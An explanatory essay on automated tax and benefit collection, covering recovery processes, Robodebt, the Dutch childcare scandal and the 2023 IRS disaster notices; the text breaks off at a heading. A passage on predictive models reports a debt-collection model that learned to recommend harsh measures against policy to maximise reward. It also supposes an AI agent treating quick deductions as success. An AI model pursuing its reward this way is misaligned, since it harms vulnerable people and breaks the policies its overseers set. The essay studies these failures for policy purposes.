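# Emergency rules and human discretion in automated tax and benefit systems

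## How automated collection works and where an emergency could change it

Tax and benefit agencies handle far more payments than their staff could check by hand, so they leave much of the work to automated systems, software that makes or carries out decisions about who must pay and who gets paid. The same software usually runs *recovery*, which is everything an agency does to get money back, from the first demand through interest and deductions to the seizure of a tax refund. In Australia, the national audit office (ANAO) found that automated processes detected 99 per cent of the welfare debts identified in 2021–22. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Treasury Offset Program* page, the US Treasury recovered more than $3.8 billion in fiscal year 2024 by withholding payments from people who owed money to federal or state agencies.

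Most automated collection follows a calendar. If a payment has not arrived by a certain day, the software sends a letter, even if the payer's street has flooded, unless someone has set up a way to stop it. In 2023, US taxpayers in disaster areas received demands for tax that was not yet due. An agency can write exceptions into the software in advance, give someone the power to make them, or settle for having someone who can switch the software off. Comparing these options requires knowing something about what the software does on an ordinary day.

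### One debt, from data match to deduction

A family might owe 2,000 dollars because its benefits were not reduced promptly when its income rose, and its house might flood the day before the money is due. Australia is a convenient example of how such a debt is handled because Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink welfare payments, publishes its staff manual.

The debt begins as a mismatch between the income the family declared and the income in another record. At this stage it is only a potential overpayment, and the agency still has to determine whether the family legally owes anything. This is the first point where a person could intervene. Of the 1.76 million determinations that the ANAO counted in 2021–22, 7 per cent ended in a finding of no debt and another 32 per cent in a waiver. A system that demanded repayment as soon as it found a mismatch would have billed all of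 those people.

Once the agency has determined the debt, the software automatically issues a letter giving the reason, the amount and a due date 28 days away, according to Services Australia's *Managing recovery and non recovery of Centrelink debts*. The family can use that time to ask for a review or agree a repayment plan. In our example, the flood comes on day 27. On day 30, if the system has no repayment plan on record, it generates a reminder asking for full payment or a phone call within seven days. The reminder also warns of interest, seizure of money held by others, a ban on leaving the country and court action.

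A member of staff can still prevent that reminder by recording the debt as temporarily written off for "short term hardship". Other codes suppress it for people who are in prison or overseas, and the software also skips anyone who owes less than 20 dollars in total. The software already checks for these exceptions, so the difficulty is getting the right code onto the family's record within three days of a flood.

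After the due date, the agency can charge former benefit recipients interest that compounds daily and take instalments out of current recipients' payments. It can also take a tax refund, according to Services Australia's *If you don't take action to repay a Centrelink debt*. People hit by a disaster can pause their repayments, according to Services Australia's *Centrelink debt service commitments*, but they have to know this and contact the agency.

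An unpaid US tax bill follows a similar path, with harsher consequences. The IRS, the federal tax agency, charges interest, compounded daily, from the due date, plus a monthly late-payment penalty. If the taxpayer does not pay in full after the first notice, a lien (a legal claim on everything the taxpayer owns) arises automatically. The agency may then seize (levy) wages, bank accounts and Social Security benefits, and keep future refunds. An IRS employee gets involved mainly when the taxpayer asks. The IRS can mark an account "currently not collectible", but it may first ask for a statement of assets, income and expenses, with supporting documents that a flood may have just destroyed.

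When someone owes a US federal agency a debt other than tax, the Treasury often collects it. *Debt Collection Authorities under the Debt Collection Improvement Act of 1996* (2025), a proposed rule from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, describes the process. The agency that is owed money gives the debtor 60 days' notice and a chance to contest the debt, and must refer it to the Treasury by the time it is more than 120 days delinquent. Treasury software then compares outgoing federal payments with its list of debtors. When a name and taxpayer number match, it withholds some or all of the payment, which is called *offset*, and passes the money to the creditor agency, less a fee. Offset can take at most 15 per cent of a monthly benefit such as Social Security, and must leave at least $750. A family receiving $1,000 a month would lose $150 a month and need 14 months to clear a $2,000 debt, ignoring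 interest and fees.

Offsets continue until the creditor agency suspends or ends them, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's fact sheet. This is easy to miss in an emergency. If a benefit agency stops sending letters to a flooded town but does not also update the Treasury's list, the deductions will continue.

Benefit agencies can also suspend or cancel the benefit itself. Ranchordás and Scarcella describe in *Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens* how the Dutch authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal, cancelled their benefits and demanded thousands of euros back with interest. Such actions are hard to reverse. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens studied two large Dutch systems and found that when an agency retracted a decision, staff sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it and could only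 attach a note. Other agencies use the same data to make their own decisions. It is therefore much better to stop a wrong action before it takes effect than to correct it afterwards.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and AI agents

The Australian system follows a fixed rule and sends the reminder letter if 30 days have passed and there is no arrangement. Zouridis and colleagues report that software of this type decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns, while officials handled the cases it could not process or flagged as a risk. They argue that the room for judgement moved from the caseworker to the people who design the software. A program like this does not measure how much money comes in, so it is managers who "optimise collection", for example by shortening a deadline or dropping a manual check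 to save money.

A predictive model learns from past cases which returns look wrong or which action is likely to bring in the most money. Here "optimising" has a literal meaning. New York State put such a system into use in December 2009, and Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, describe it in detail. The model treats each case as a series of states $s_t$ (what the state knows about the taxpayer at step $t$), in each of which the tax department can phone, write, file a warrant, levy or do nothing. It looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing the action in each state, that maximises

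$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

where the reward $R$ is essentially dollars collected. The sum over time is there because some actions pay off only later. A warrant brings in nothing by itself, but New York law requires one before any levy. About 300 legal and business rules then determine which actions the model may choose in a given case.

New York's system was designed to maximise the dollars collected. In its first year, by the department's own count, collections rose by $83 million, or 8 per cent, while warrants fell by 9 per cent and levies by 3 per cent. But *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (Cao and Zhu, 2021) describes a debt-collection model that tended towards harshness. It was built on five years of data from an Australian government agency, covering 61,361 debtors and ten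 possible actions. A few strong actions almost always earned a high reward, so the model tended to recommend tough measures for everyone, all the time, mostly in breach of government policy. The researchers corrected for this in training by dividing each reward by the square of the time step at which the agency had taken the action. How harsh such a model is seems to depend on how its builders score success and which actions they rule out.

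Neither approach deals with a flood by itself. Miller and colleagues' example inputs include the number of payments since the last action and the tax paid in the previous year. A flood would show up in such data only as a missed payment, which looks the same as unwillingness to pay. But the 300 rules have an obvious place for an exception, since "No levy on a taxpayer in a declared disaster county" would be one more rule.

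The newest systems are AI agents, which use a language model to read a case, decide on steps and act through other software. Kerry Thornhill's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026) reports that an IRS official announced a pilot on 13 November 2026 in which older machine-learning models flag suspicious returns, an agent builds the case in the later stages of a possible fraud inquiry, and a person decides. Such an agent optimises for whatever its instructions and its developers' tests count as success, which need not be a dollar amount. If success is the number of cases closed, a quick deduction from a flooded family's benefit might count as a good result. But an agent could also read the family's letter about the flood, which a 30-day timer cannot do.

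Agencies are adopting these tools faster than they are assessing them. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some. The ANAO counted 43 AI models in production at the Australian Taxation Office in May 2024. That August, 74 per cent of the tax office's models still lacked a completed data ethics assessment.

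Even so, most of the documented failures come from fixed rules that kept running, not from a model that learned to pursue money. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people through averages and automatic letters. In the Dutch scandal, a risk model helped to select families, but rigid repayment rules caused much of the harm. Zajko (2023) argues in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that the problems people now blame on AI in welfare, such as suspicion of claimants and opaque decisions, are much older than machine learning. Cao and Zhu's over-tough model shows that learned models are a real danger too, but an agency that wants to protect people in the next flood should probably review its letter schedule first.

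### What could happen to the flooded family

Suppose that on day 27 in the earlier example, the agency has a rule that stops recovery for 90 days for everyone in a county where the government declares a disaster. This is an *emergency rule*, a rule someone sets in advance to change what the system does when a stated condition is met. The declaration is its *trigger*. Once it is made, the family doesn't have to do anything, and no reminder arrives on day 30.

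What the family has then is a *hold*, a temporary stop. It still owes 2,000 dollars. Whether the debt grows in the meantime is a separate choice, and agencies make it differently: the IRS keeps adding interest and penalties to an account it has marked as not collectible, while a pause at Services Australia also protects the family from interest. A *waiver* is a permanent decision not to collect, after which the family owes nothing. (An Australian "temporary write-off" is, despite the name, a hold.)

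Suppose that only one street flooded and nobody declared a disaster. The family needs an official with *discretion*, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances. The official might grant a hold, accept 20 dollars a month or insist on payment. A *hardship clause* lets the agency depart from a rule that would otherwise bind it if following the rule would be unreasonably harsh on someone. If the law required a deduction at a fixed rate, an official could spare the family that deduction only under such a clause. The case reaches the official by *referral*, perhaps because the software passes on any online form with the flood damage box ticked.

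An *override* is an act by an authorised person that stops or changes what the system would otherwise do, such as a manager cancelling tonight's batch of letters to the family's postcode. A person who can override the system may not have the legal power to excuse people from what they owe, and agencies have confused the two. The ANAO found that Services Australia treated some of its disaster and pandemic pauses as administrative decisions, although the power to write off a debt for a period comes from legislation.

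### Four designs

The simplest design has no exception for emergencies. The reminder goes out on day 30, and the family can complain afterwards. This design costs little to run, is predictable, and treats everyone alike in the narrow sense that everyone gets the same letter.

An emergency rule stops the letter for the whole county at once, and nobody has to apply. But it also covers the neighbour on the hill whose house is dry, and it misses the family if the declaration comes two days late or ends at the county line.

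An official with discretion can tell the two households apart, but only if the agency has enough staff and the family can reach them. The ANAO found that Services Australia processed only 51 per cent of the potential overpayments awaiting a decision in 2021–22. Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount had barely changed despite more than 4,000 hires in 2026.

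That shortage makes the fourth design, a machine with discretion, tempting. An AI agent would read the family's message, look up the flood and grant the hold, at any hour and for thousands of families at once. It could also refuse thousands of them for the same bad reason, and it is far from clear that a law giving discretion to an official allows software to exercise it. The IRS pilot stops short of this design because a person makes the decision.

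These designs suit different problems. When one family falls on hard times, only the family knows the facts, so the agency needs some evidence, and an official can weigh the case without holding up many others. When a river floods a whole region, everyone knows about the flood, thousands of people need the same relief on the same day, and many of them have no phone, post or papers with which to ask for it. There are too many cases for officials to decide one by one. By the ANAO's figures, some 1.34 million Australian welfare debts were under temporary write-off in June 2022, largely because of pandemic and disaster pauses, and the agency had made only 1.76 million debt determinations of any kind in the whole year. A rule can handle that volume, but it does not help a family that has lost just as much when only its own street flooded, because no disaster will be declared.

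## What Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show about missing discretion

People who want a human to be able to stop an automated system often cite two scandals, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used averaged income to claim back welfare payments. In the Dutch case, the tax authority's benefits office made parents repay a full year of childcare benefit, sometimes because they had paid slightly too little of the childcare bill. Neither scandal began with an emergency. The rules that caused the harm applied every day, which limits how much an emergency exception could have helped.

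### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on income in each fortnight. A person who earns nothing in a fortnight can get the full amount for it, even if she earned well a few months earlier. Recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a total for the year or for some period within it.

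The Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, compared these two sets of numbers. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight, the department inferred that she had under-reported and invited her to prove otherwise. If she didn't, it demanded part of the benefit back.

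Let $Y$ be a person's income for the year, $y_t$ the income she reported for fortnight $t$, and $B(y)$ the benefit due to someone who earns $y$ in a fortnight. The debt is then roughly

$$D = \sum_{t}\left[B(y_t) - B\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right)\right]$$

where the sum covers the fortnights she spent on benefit.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports that she earned nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. (These rates are simpler than the real ones.)

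Her average income is $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, and someone who earned that much each fortnight would get only $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, so she is billed $6,435 even though she owes nothing.

The mistake comes from counting wages from her old job as if she had earned them while unemployed. It would not affect someone on the same wage all year, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. Students were especially exposed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, so an annual total can mix months of work with months of study.

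Something like this happened to Deanna Amato, a café worker who began a full-time course in February 2012 and received a student benefit from that April. According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from the court case she later brought, the department divided her $24,811 of annual earnings by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. It then replaced every amount she had reported with that figure, which produced a debt of $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10.

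When the department eventually obtained her actual earnings, it found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 and underpaid her by $486.64 in other fortnights.

### What became of the human check

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the commission's account of how the department matched data before 2015. Each year the department selected the mismatches that looked most like real overpayments, about 20,000 in all. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement that the figure was right.

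Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken 43 years. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure, and the savings depended on doing nearly all of the work online. So the department reversed the burden of proof and accepted the tax office figure unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients had to do this for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

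The department knew from its 2015 pilots that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The rest might have moved house or not understood the letter, but the system averaged their income anyway. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts from averaging, which was 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The online version of Robodebt that the department rolled out in 2016 had almost no human involvement. But Amato's debt came from a successor programme, which began around February 2017 and assigned an officer to people who had not replied. The Commonwealth of Australia agreed to an unusually detailed account of what this officer did.

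On the morning of 27 February 2018, an officer ran the averaging calculation and phoned Amato, who didn't answer. An officer called again the next day without reaching her, then checked her file and decided that she owed the money. The review took about 27 hours. The department had sent its letters to an address that Amato had left in 2014, and one of the two registered letters had already come back.

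The check achieved so little because of the rules in the staff manual. Officers could use the earnings a person had reported at the time only if they could verify them in conversation with her. If they could not reach her, they could use only averaged tax data or income that the department had previously verified. After two failed phone calls, they had to treat the result as accurate enough to establish a debt, and could not conclude instead that the department did not know what she had earned.

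A further human review did not help much either. When Amato complained in February 2019, an officer doing a "quality check" noticed that the calculation started two weeks too early and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but the calculation still relied on averaged income. The department wrote to her employer and her bank for the real figures only after she sued. The employer answered within a week and the bank within about two, and the debt then fell to $1.48.

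### How the courts and inquiries dealt with Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with legislation that required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while that proposal was being prepared, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

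In November 2019, Amato's case produced the first court orders, without a contested judgment. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that both sides agreed to orders that the decision to raise the debt was wrong, and that the government conceded its calculation of the debt was unlawful.

A class action extended this to everyone else. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy declared that a debt decision was not valid if the Commonwealth had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant fortnightly income. An average can be good evidence about someone with a steady wage, but the department mistakenly used averages without checking whether people's wages were steady.

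The Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to withdraw the debts, refund the money and pay a further $112 million.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also uncovered thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2021. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

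That claim led to another settlement rather than a trial. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier payments. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for running the settlement, and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

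People who repaid an unlawful debt can generally take $1,750 without proving any loss. Others can take $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the individual ones from mid-2028, so some people will wait more than a decade after their first letter for their last payment.

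The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that Services Australia should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. This hold would be available at any time and triggered by a dispute rather than a disaster. It would have protected many people who argued with the department and kept paying in the meantime, but it would not have helped those who never received the department's letter.

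### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, with a larger share for lower incomes, and parents pay the rest. The benefits office pays an advance during the year and works out the correct amount afterwards. Until October 2019, parents who could not show that they had paid the whole bill could lose the whole benefit.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2019), the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, gave parliament a worked example. A family with an income of €35,000 is entitled to 90 per cent of its childcare costs. The childcare provider charges €10,000, of which the parents pay €9,500.

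| | Old method | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare bill | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Amount the parents paid the provider | €9,500 | €9,500 |
| Advance from the benefits office | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| Entitlement | €0 | €8,550 |
| Amount to repay | €9,000 | €450 |

Under the proportional method, the office pays 90 per cent of what the parents actually spent, so they lose 90 cents for each euro they failed to pay. Under the old method the missing €500 cost them €9,000, or €18 for each missing euro. (The minister's letter also mentions a total debt of €9,500 under the old method, but that includes the €500 the parents still owe the childcare provider.)

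Families on this income rarely have €9,000 to spare. Repaying it over the standard 24 months would take €375 a month. The office offered longer, personal payment plans, but refused them to parents it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), the government's explanatory memorandum to a bill in the lower house of parliament, acknowledges that this could push people on low incomes below subsistence level.

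In 2013 the office began using a risk-scoring model to decide which applications its staff should examine, and some families came under scrutiny as a result. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn why the scores were high. An official in that position can check whether the paperwork is complete, but can hardly judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

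Other families came under scrutiny because of where they had arranged their childcare. A fraud team called CAF investigated childcare organisations and agencies and passed its findings to the benefits office, which then investigated the parents who had used them. The state secretary for finance sent parliament a list of 167 such cases involving benefits. In the best-known case, CAF 11, an advisory committee found that the benefits office had shown institutional bias against the parents. When some parents asked for their files to find out what they had supposedly done wrong, they received documents with large parts blacked out.

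Officials investigated families, assessed evidence and decided who counted as grossly negligent. But neither they nor the model had to calculate a sensible repayment, because the all-or-nothing rule had already fixed the amount.

### The rulings of October 2019 and the hardship law

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State's judicial division, the highest Dutch court for these cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in two rulings. Under one, the office may calculate a partial entitlement instead of setting it at zero if parents have paid part of their childcare bill.

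The other ruling covered families that really had received too much. Before reclaiming the money, the office has to weigh the interests involved, and in special circumstances it may reduce the amount or drop the claim. This applies to every benefit under the general act on income-dependent schemes (the Awir), not only childcare benefits. This ruling gave officials discretion, whereas the entitlement ruling replaced a bad rule.

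The government then proposed a hardship law, which parliament passed in 2020. The Tweede Kamer memorandum describes four provisions. The first added proportionality and the weighing of interests to the Awir. The second widened the existing hardship clause so that it could help individuals or whole groups when the rules had consequences that nobody foresaw or intended. The third created a scheme for families whose cases were too old for the office to reopen, since it could normally go back only five years to revise a decision in someone's favour. The fourth was a safety net that allowed special payments in very distressing cases that all the other measures had failed to resolve.

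An advisory committee had suggested reopening only decisions that involved at least €10,000 in a year, with an exception for distressing cases. The family in the minister's example owed €9,000 and would have fallen below that threshold, which shows that a remedy for a harsh cut-off can itself include one.

### Whether the law ever required all-or-nothing recovery

Lawyers still disagree about whose mistake this was. If the statute left the benefits office no choice, parliament should have given it a hardship power much earlier. Otherwise, the office had discretion all along, and the people who could have used it failed to do so.

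The court, the Raad van State, published its own account in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It accepted the office's strict interpretation from 2011 to 2019 because a uniform rule treated everyone equally and made the law predictable. It still considers the outcome appropriate for parents who could not account for any of the money. For parents who could account for part of it, the court concluded that the rule was too harsh and that it "could and should" have changed its approach earlier. It apologised for failing to give those parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. It also noted that from about 2015 it had been scrutinising the government more closely in other fields, such as home closures and housing fines, but not in childcare benefit cases.

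Critics such as the constitutional lawyer Leonard Besselink say that the statute never gave a basis for the all-or-nothing rule, so the court's error went beyond keeping to a strict reading for too long. The amount of childcare benefit depended on things like income, hours of care and price, and no provision treated a partly paid bill as no bill at all.

The best textual argument for the strict line is a clause in the Awir under which a recipient owes a reclaimed amount "in full". The clause seems to leave little room for mercy once the office has calculated the amount, but it doesn't determine how large that amount should be. In the minister's example, the parents could satisfy the clause by repaying €450.

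The way the rule ended also supports the critics. Parliament had not changed the statute when the court abandoned the rule in October 2019. The court found room for a proportional calculation within the existing law, relying on a general duty of proportionality in Dutch administrative law that had applied throughout the period. It is hard to see how the law could have required a zero entitlement in 2018 but not in 2019. The court's earlier position on reclaiming money was easier to defend, given the words "in full", but the court abandoned that position too without new legislation.

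The Awir already contained a hardship clause during the scandal, and the 2020 law only had to widen it. This matters for anyone drafting an exception today, because discretion may help almost nobody if the agency and the courts both read it narrowly.

### Whether an override would have prevented the harm

In *Robodebt*, Donald Moynihan sensibly advises agencies to keep humans in the loop to warn of automation failures, and argues that Robodebt need not have failed if policymakers had listened to warnings. People often make the stronger claim that somebody with a stop button would have prevented both scandals. We can check this claim for Robodebt because the department did press something like a stop button.

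In January 2017, after weeks of news stories about wrong debts, the department paused the online system. The department worked on the problems recipients had encountered but left the averaging in place. A successor programme started around February. In April, the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled, concluded that the system complied with the law. Averaging continued until November 2019.

Permanently stopping Robodebt in January 2017 would have spared many people. By then, 99,404 people had averaged debts, less than a quarter of the eventual 433,000, although the smaller number covers only the online version. The officials in charge could already stop the scheme, but they chose to continue despite complaints from the public, concerns from their own staff and legal advice from 2014. An additional override would have helped only if it had belonged to someone independent of the savings target,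 or if the law had required someone to use it.

An emergency switch would have done much less. Robodebt ran for about 52 months, so a three-month national hold would have covered around 6 per cent of that time and only postponed the debts. When the hold ended, the imaginary worker would still have faced a demand for $6,435. If a flood rule had stopped every letter to Townsville during the floods of early 2019, the averaged debts there would still have been unlawful when the letters resumed.

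In the Netherlands, too, a hold would have given the family in the minister's example longer to find €9,000, when the right amount was €450. The extra time would have helped somewhat, and in Australia it might have let some people find old payslips. But either system could have had an excellent emergency procedure and still caused most of the same harm.

### What discretion could and could not have repaired

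Amato's officer needed fairly modest discretion, enough to decide that the evidence was too weak and to ask the employer. That would have fixed her case in about a week. But it was incompatible with Robodebt as the government designed it, because the available staff could not have done the same for 866,857 cases. If officers had made these checks, the scheme would have shrunk back towards the old 20,000 reviews a year. The budget might have lost little, since the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the recoverable money.

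A power to waive debts would have been a poorer solution. Most of Amato's debt did not exist, so there was almost nothing to waive. If an official had waived the full $2,924 out of sympathy, she would have been fine. But leniency toward some people would not have made the debts lawful, and someone with the same invented debt and a slightly higher income would still have had to pay.

Discretion could have helped Dutch parents more, because many of them really had been somewhat overpaid. An official who could weigh the consequences might have cut a €9,000 claim to €450, or to nothing for a family in serious trouble. But parents would have had to ask for this from an office that suspected many of them of fraud. That office already used its judgement to decide who had been grossly negligent, and as a result some of the poorest families could not get an affordable payment plan. Changing the formula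 helped everyone who had paid part of their childcare bill, whether or not an official believed them. Discretion works better after that change, when only unusual cases are left.

Discretion also has to reach people in time. The Dutch office's ordinary power to reopen decisions stopped at five years, so the oldest cases needed a special law. Amato could not have asked for leniency when the department raised her debt in March 2018 or when it took her $1,709.87 tax refund that September, because she only found out about both from her accountant in January 2019.

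## When demands for payment went out during disasters

Robodebt billed many people for money they did not owe. In 2023 the IRS mistakenly demanded payment from about 1.2 million people who did owe money but still had months to pay it. The IRS had already used an emergency rule to extend their deadlines because storms had hit their part of the country. The demands still warned of interest and penalties.

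### How a postponed tax still led to a demand

From December 2022 to April 2023, a series of federal disaster declarations covered 57 of California's 58 counties and parts of seven other states. US law allows the Treasury to postpone tax deadlines in disaster areas for up to a year. For most of California, the IRS moved the deadline for filing and paying to 16 October 2023 without requiring taxpayers to apply.

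Suppose a Californian family owes $2,000, files its return on 1 April and plans to pay in October. The IRS processes the return and formally records the tax, a step called assessment, on 20 April. Section 6303(a) of the tax code requires the IRS to send a notice and demand for payment within 60 days of assessment, in this case by 19 June. On 22 May the IRS's software finds a filed return, an assessment and an unpaid balance, and issues a CP14 letter. The payment deadline in the letter is 12 June, which is 18 weeks too early.

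The 21-day deadline comes from another provision, under which the IRS charges no interest on the amount in the demand if the taxpayer pays within 21 days (ten days for balances above $100,000). The software used this deadline for everyone. The IRS had not reprogrammed it to use the postponed date, according to *Disaster Relief*, a blog post by the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers.

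Only people who filed early got these letters. If the family's neighbour waited until October to file, she got no letter because the IRS had not yet assessed her tax.

Section 6303(b) of the tax code already generally prohibited the IRS from demanding payment before the "last date prescribed for payment", as the tax-law site Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Disaster Related Extension of Deadlines Act* (2025) explains. The dispute was over whether a disaster postponement changes that date, and the IRS thought it did not. Section 7508A, which governs disaster relief, allows the IRS to "disregard" a period of time when taxpayers miss a deadline. On the IRS's reading, the original April date remained the prescribed one, even though taxpayers would face no consequences for missing it. The IRS therefore had to demand the money by June, although the family had until October to pay.

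This reading was narrow but not absurd, because elsewhere the tax code also distinguished between postponing a deadline and extending it. Some disaster victims lost refunds because of that distinction. The IRS could generally refund only tax paid in the three years before the claim, a period lengthened by any extension of time for filing the original return. A disaster postponement did not count as an extension, so people who used the extra months to file could claim a refund on time and still not get it.

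The 60-day rule explains why the family got a letter in May, but not why the letter had the wrong due date. In the same blog post, the Taxpayer Advocate Service urged the IRS either to delay the demands or to print the postponed date on page one. Printing the postponed date would apparently have satisfied the IRS's own reading of the law, but the agency could not quickly change its forms or software.

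The IRS puts one of two codes on accounts in a disaster area, and neither would have stopped the family's demand for payment. According to *25.16.1 Program Guidelines* (2023), the part of the IRS staff manual that covers disasters, the ordinary code gave people more time to file and pay but did not suspend compliance work. The stronger code, for the most catastrophic disasters, also stopped the mailing of notices, but with an explicit exception for demands under section 6303. The IRS had evidently decided that these demands should go out even after a catastrophe.

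The agency also had a recent warning about inaccurate notices. Between April and July 2020, it eased payment rules and postponed some compliance work because of the pandemic. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) examined that relief and reported in *People First Initiative Actions Helped Taxpayers During the Pandemic* (2021) that many taxpayers received inaccurate collection notices.

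### How many people paid too early

The inspector general also investigated the 2023 letters. TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Clearly Inform Taxpayers* (2024) matched them against tax accounts in the disaster areas and counted payments that arrived before the postponed date.

| | Individuals | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Received a demand | about 1.2 million | about 108,000 |
| Total demanded | nearly $6.7 billion | $651.9 million |
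| Paid before the postponed date | 358,152 (30.9%) | 31,151 (28.8%) |
| Total paid early | $1.1 billion | $69.6 million |

The individuals who paid early sent in about $3,100 on average. That was a lot of money for a family to pay months ahead of time when it needed a hotel room or a new roof.

TIGTA wrote that early payment "may indicate" confusion, not that the letters misled all 358,152 people. It estimated that "potentially thousands" paid early because they did not know how long they had. It added that the relief covers whole counties, including people the disaster did not affect, and that some people pay early "simply because they can".

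The inspectors looked at payments made within 35 days of the notice, so a connection with the letter is plausible. But they had no comparison group of similar people whose letters had the right date, so the number who paid because of the letter could be anywhere from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand. A study of early payments after the IRS improved its letters in 2024 might narrow that range.

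Counting early payments also leaves out people who worried about the letter but did not pay. Many of them contacted the IRS, the Taxpayer Advocate Service or their accountants. They had to find out that they could ignore the date in the letter, because the IRS would not charge interest or penalties if they paid by the postponed deadline.

### From a note on page four to a new law

The IRS included its first remedy in the original mailing. It put a short paragraph about disaster relief on the back of page four of the demand, after three pages asking for payment. It also enclosed a general insert telling people that they might qualify for more time.

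On 7 June 2023, after complaints from taxpayers, accountants and Congress, the IRS (2023) apologised for any confusion. It explained that the notices were "sent out as a legal requirement" and asked people not to call. That month it replaced the general insert with one stating that the recipient had automatically received more time. On 28 June it announced a follow-up letter, which went to people whose demands were dated between 15 May and 11 June.

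Neither the new insert nor the follow-up letter gave the deadline. Both directed people to a web page, and the letter had a code they could scan with a phone. Anyone who had lost power or a phone in the storm would have had trouble using the page or the code. The page listed relief for many disasters, so each taxpayer had to look up a date that the IRS had already set for the whole county.

In the week of 27 May 2024, the IRS finally began mailing a coversheet with the postponed deadline and a request to disregard the date in the notice behind it. That notice was still the ordinary CP14, which started on page three, as the IRS explains on its page about the coversheet. The Taxpayer Advocate found the two documents together "hardly comforting" and would have preferred a single letter at the right time with the right date, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers*.

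The IRS was looking into such a letter, called a CP14D, but expected "extensive programming challenges" and did not plan to have it before the 2025 filing season. Businesses did not even have a coversheet when TIGTA reported in September 2024, although the IRS agreed to explore one.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) asked Congress to tie the demand for payment to the postponed deadline. The House passed a bill that did this on 1 April 2025, the Senate passed it on 11 December, and the president signed it on 26 December. Under the *Disaster Related Extension of Deadlines Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the "last date prescribed for payment" in section 6303(b) now reflects any period that the IRS disregards because of a disaster.

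The existing ban on demanding payment before the prescribed date now applied, so Congress did not need to write a new one. For the family in the example, that date would move from April to 16 October, and the IRS generally could not demand payment before then. The change covers notices issued after the law took effect. The act also fixed the refund problem.

### What has changed at the IRS since the law

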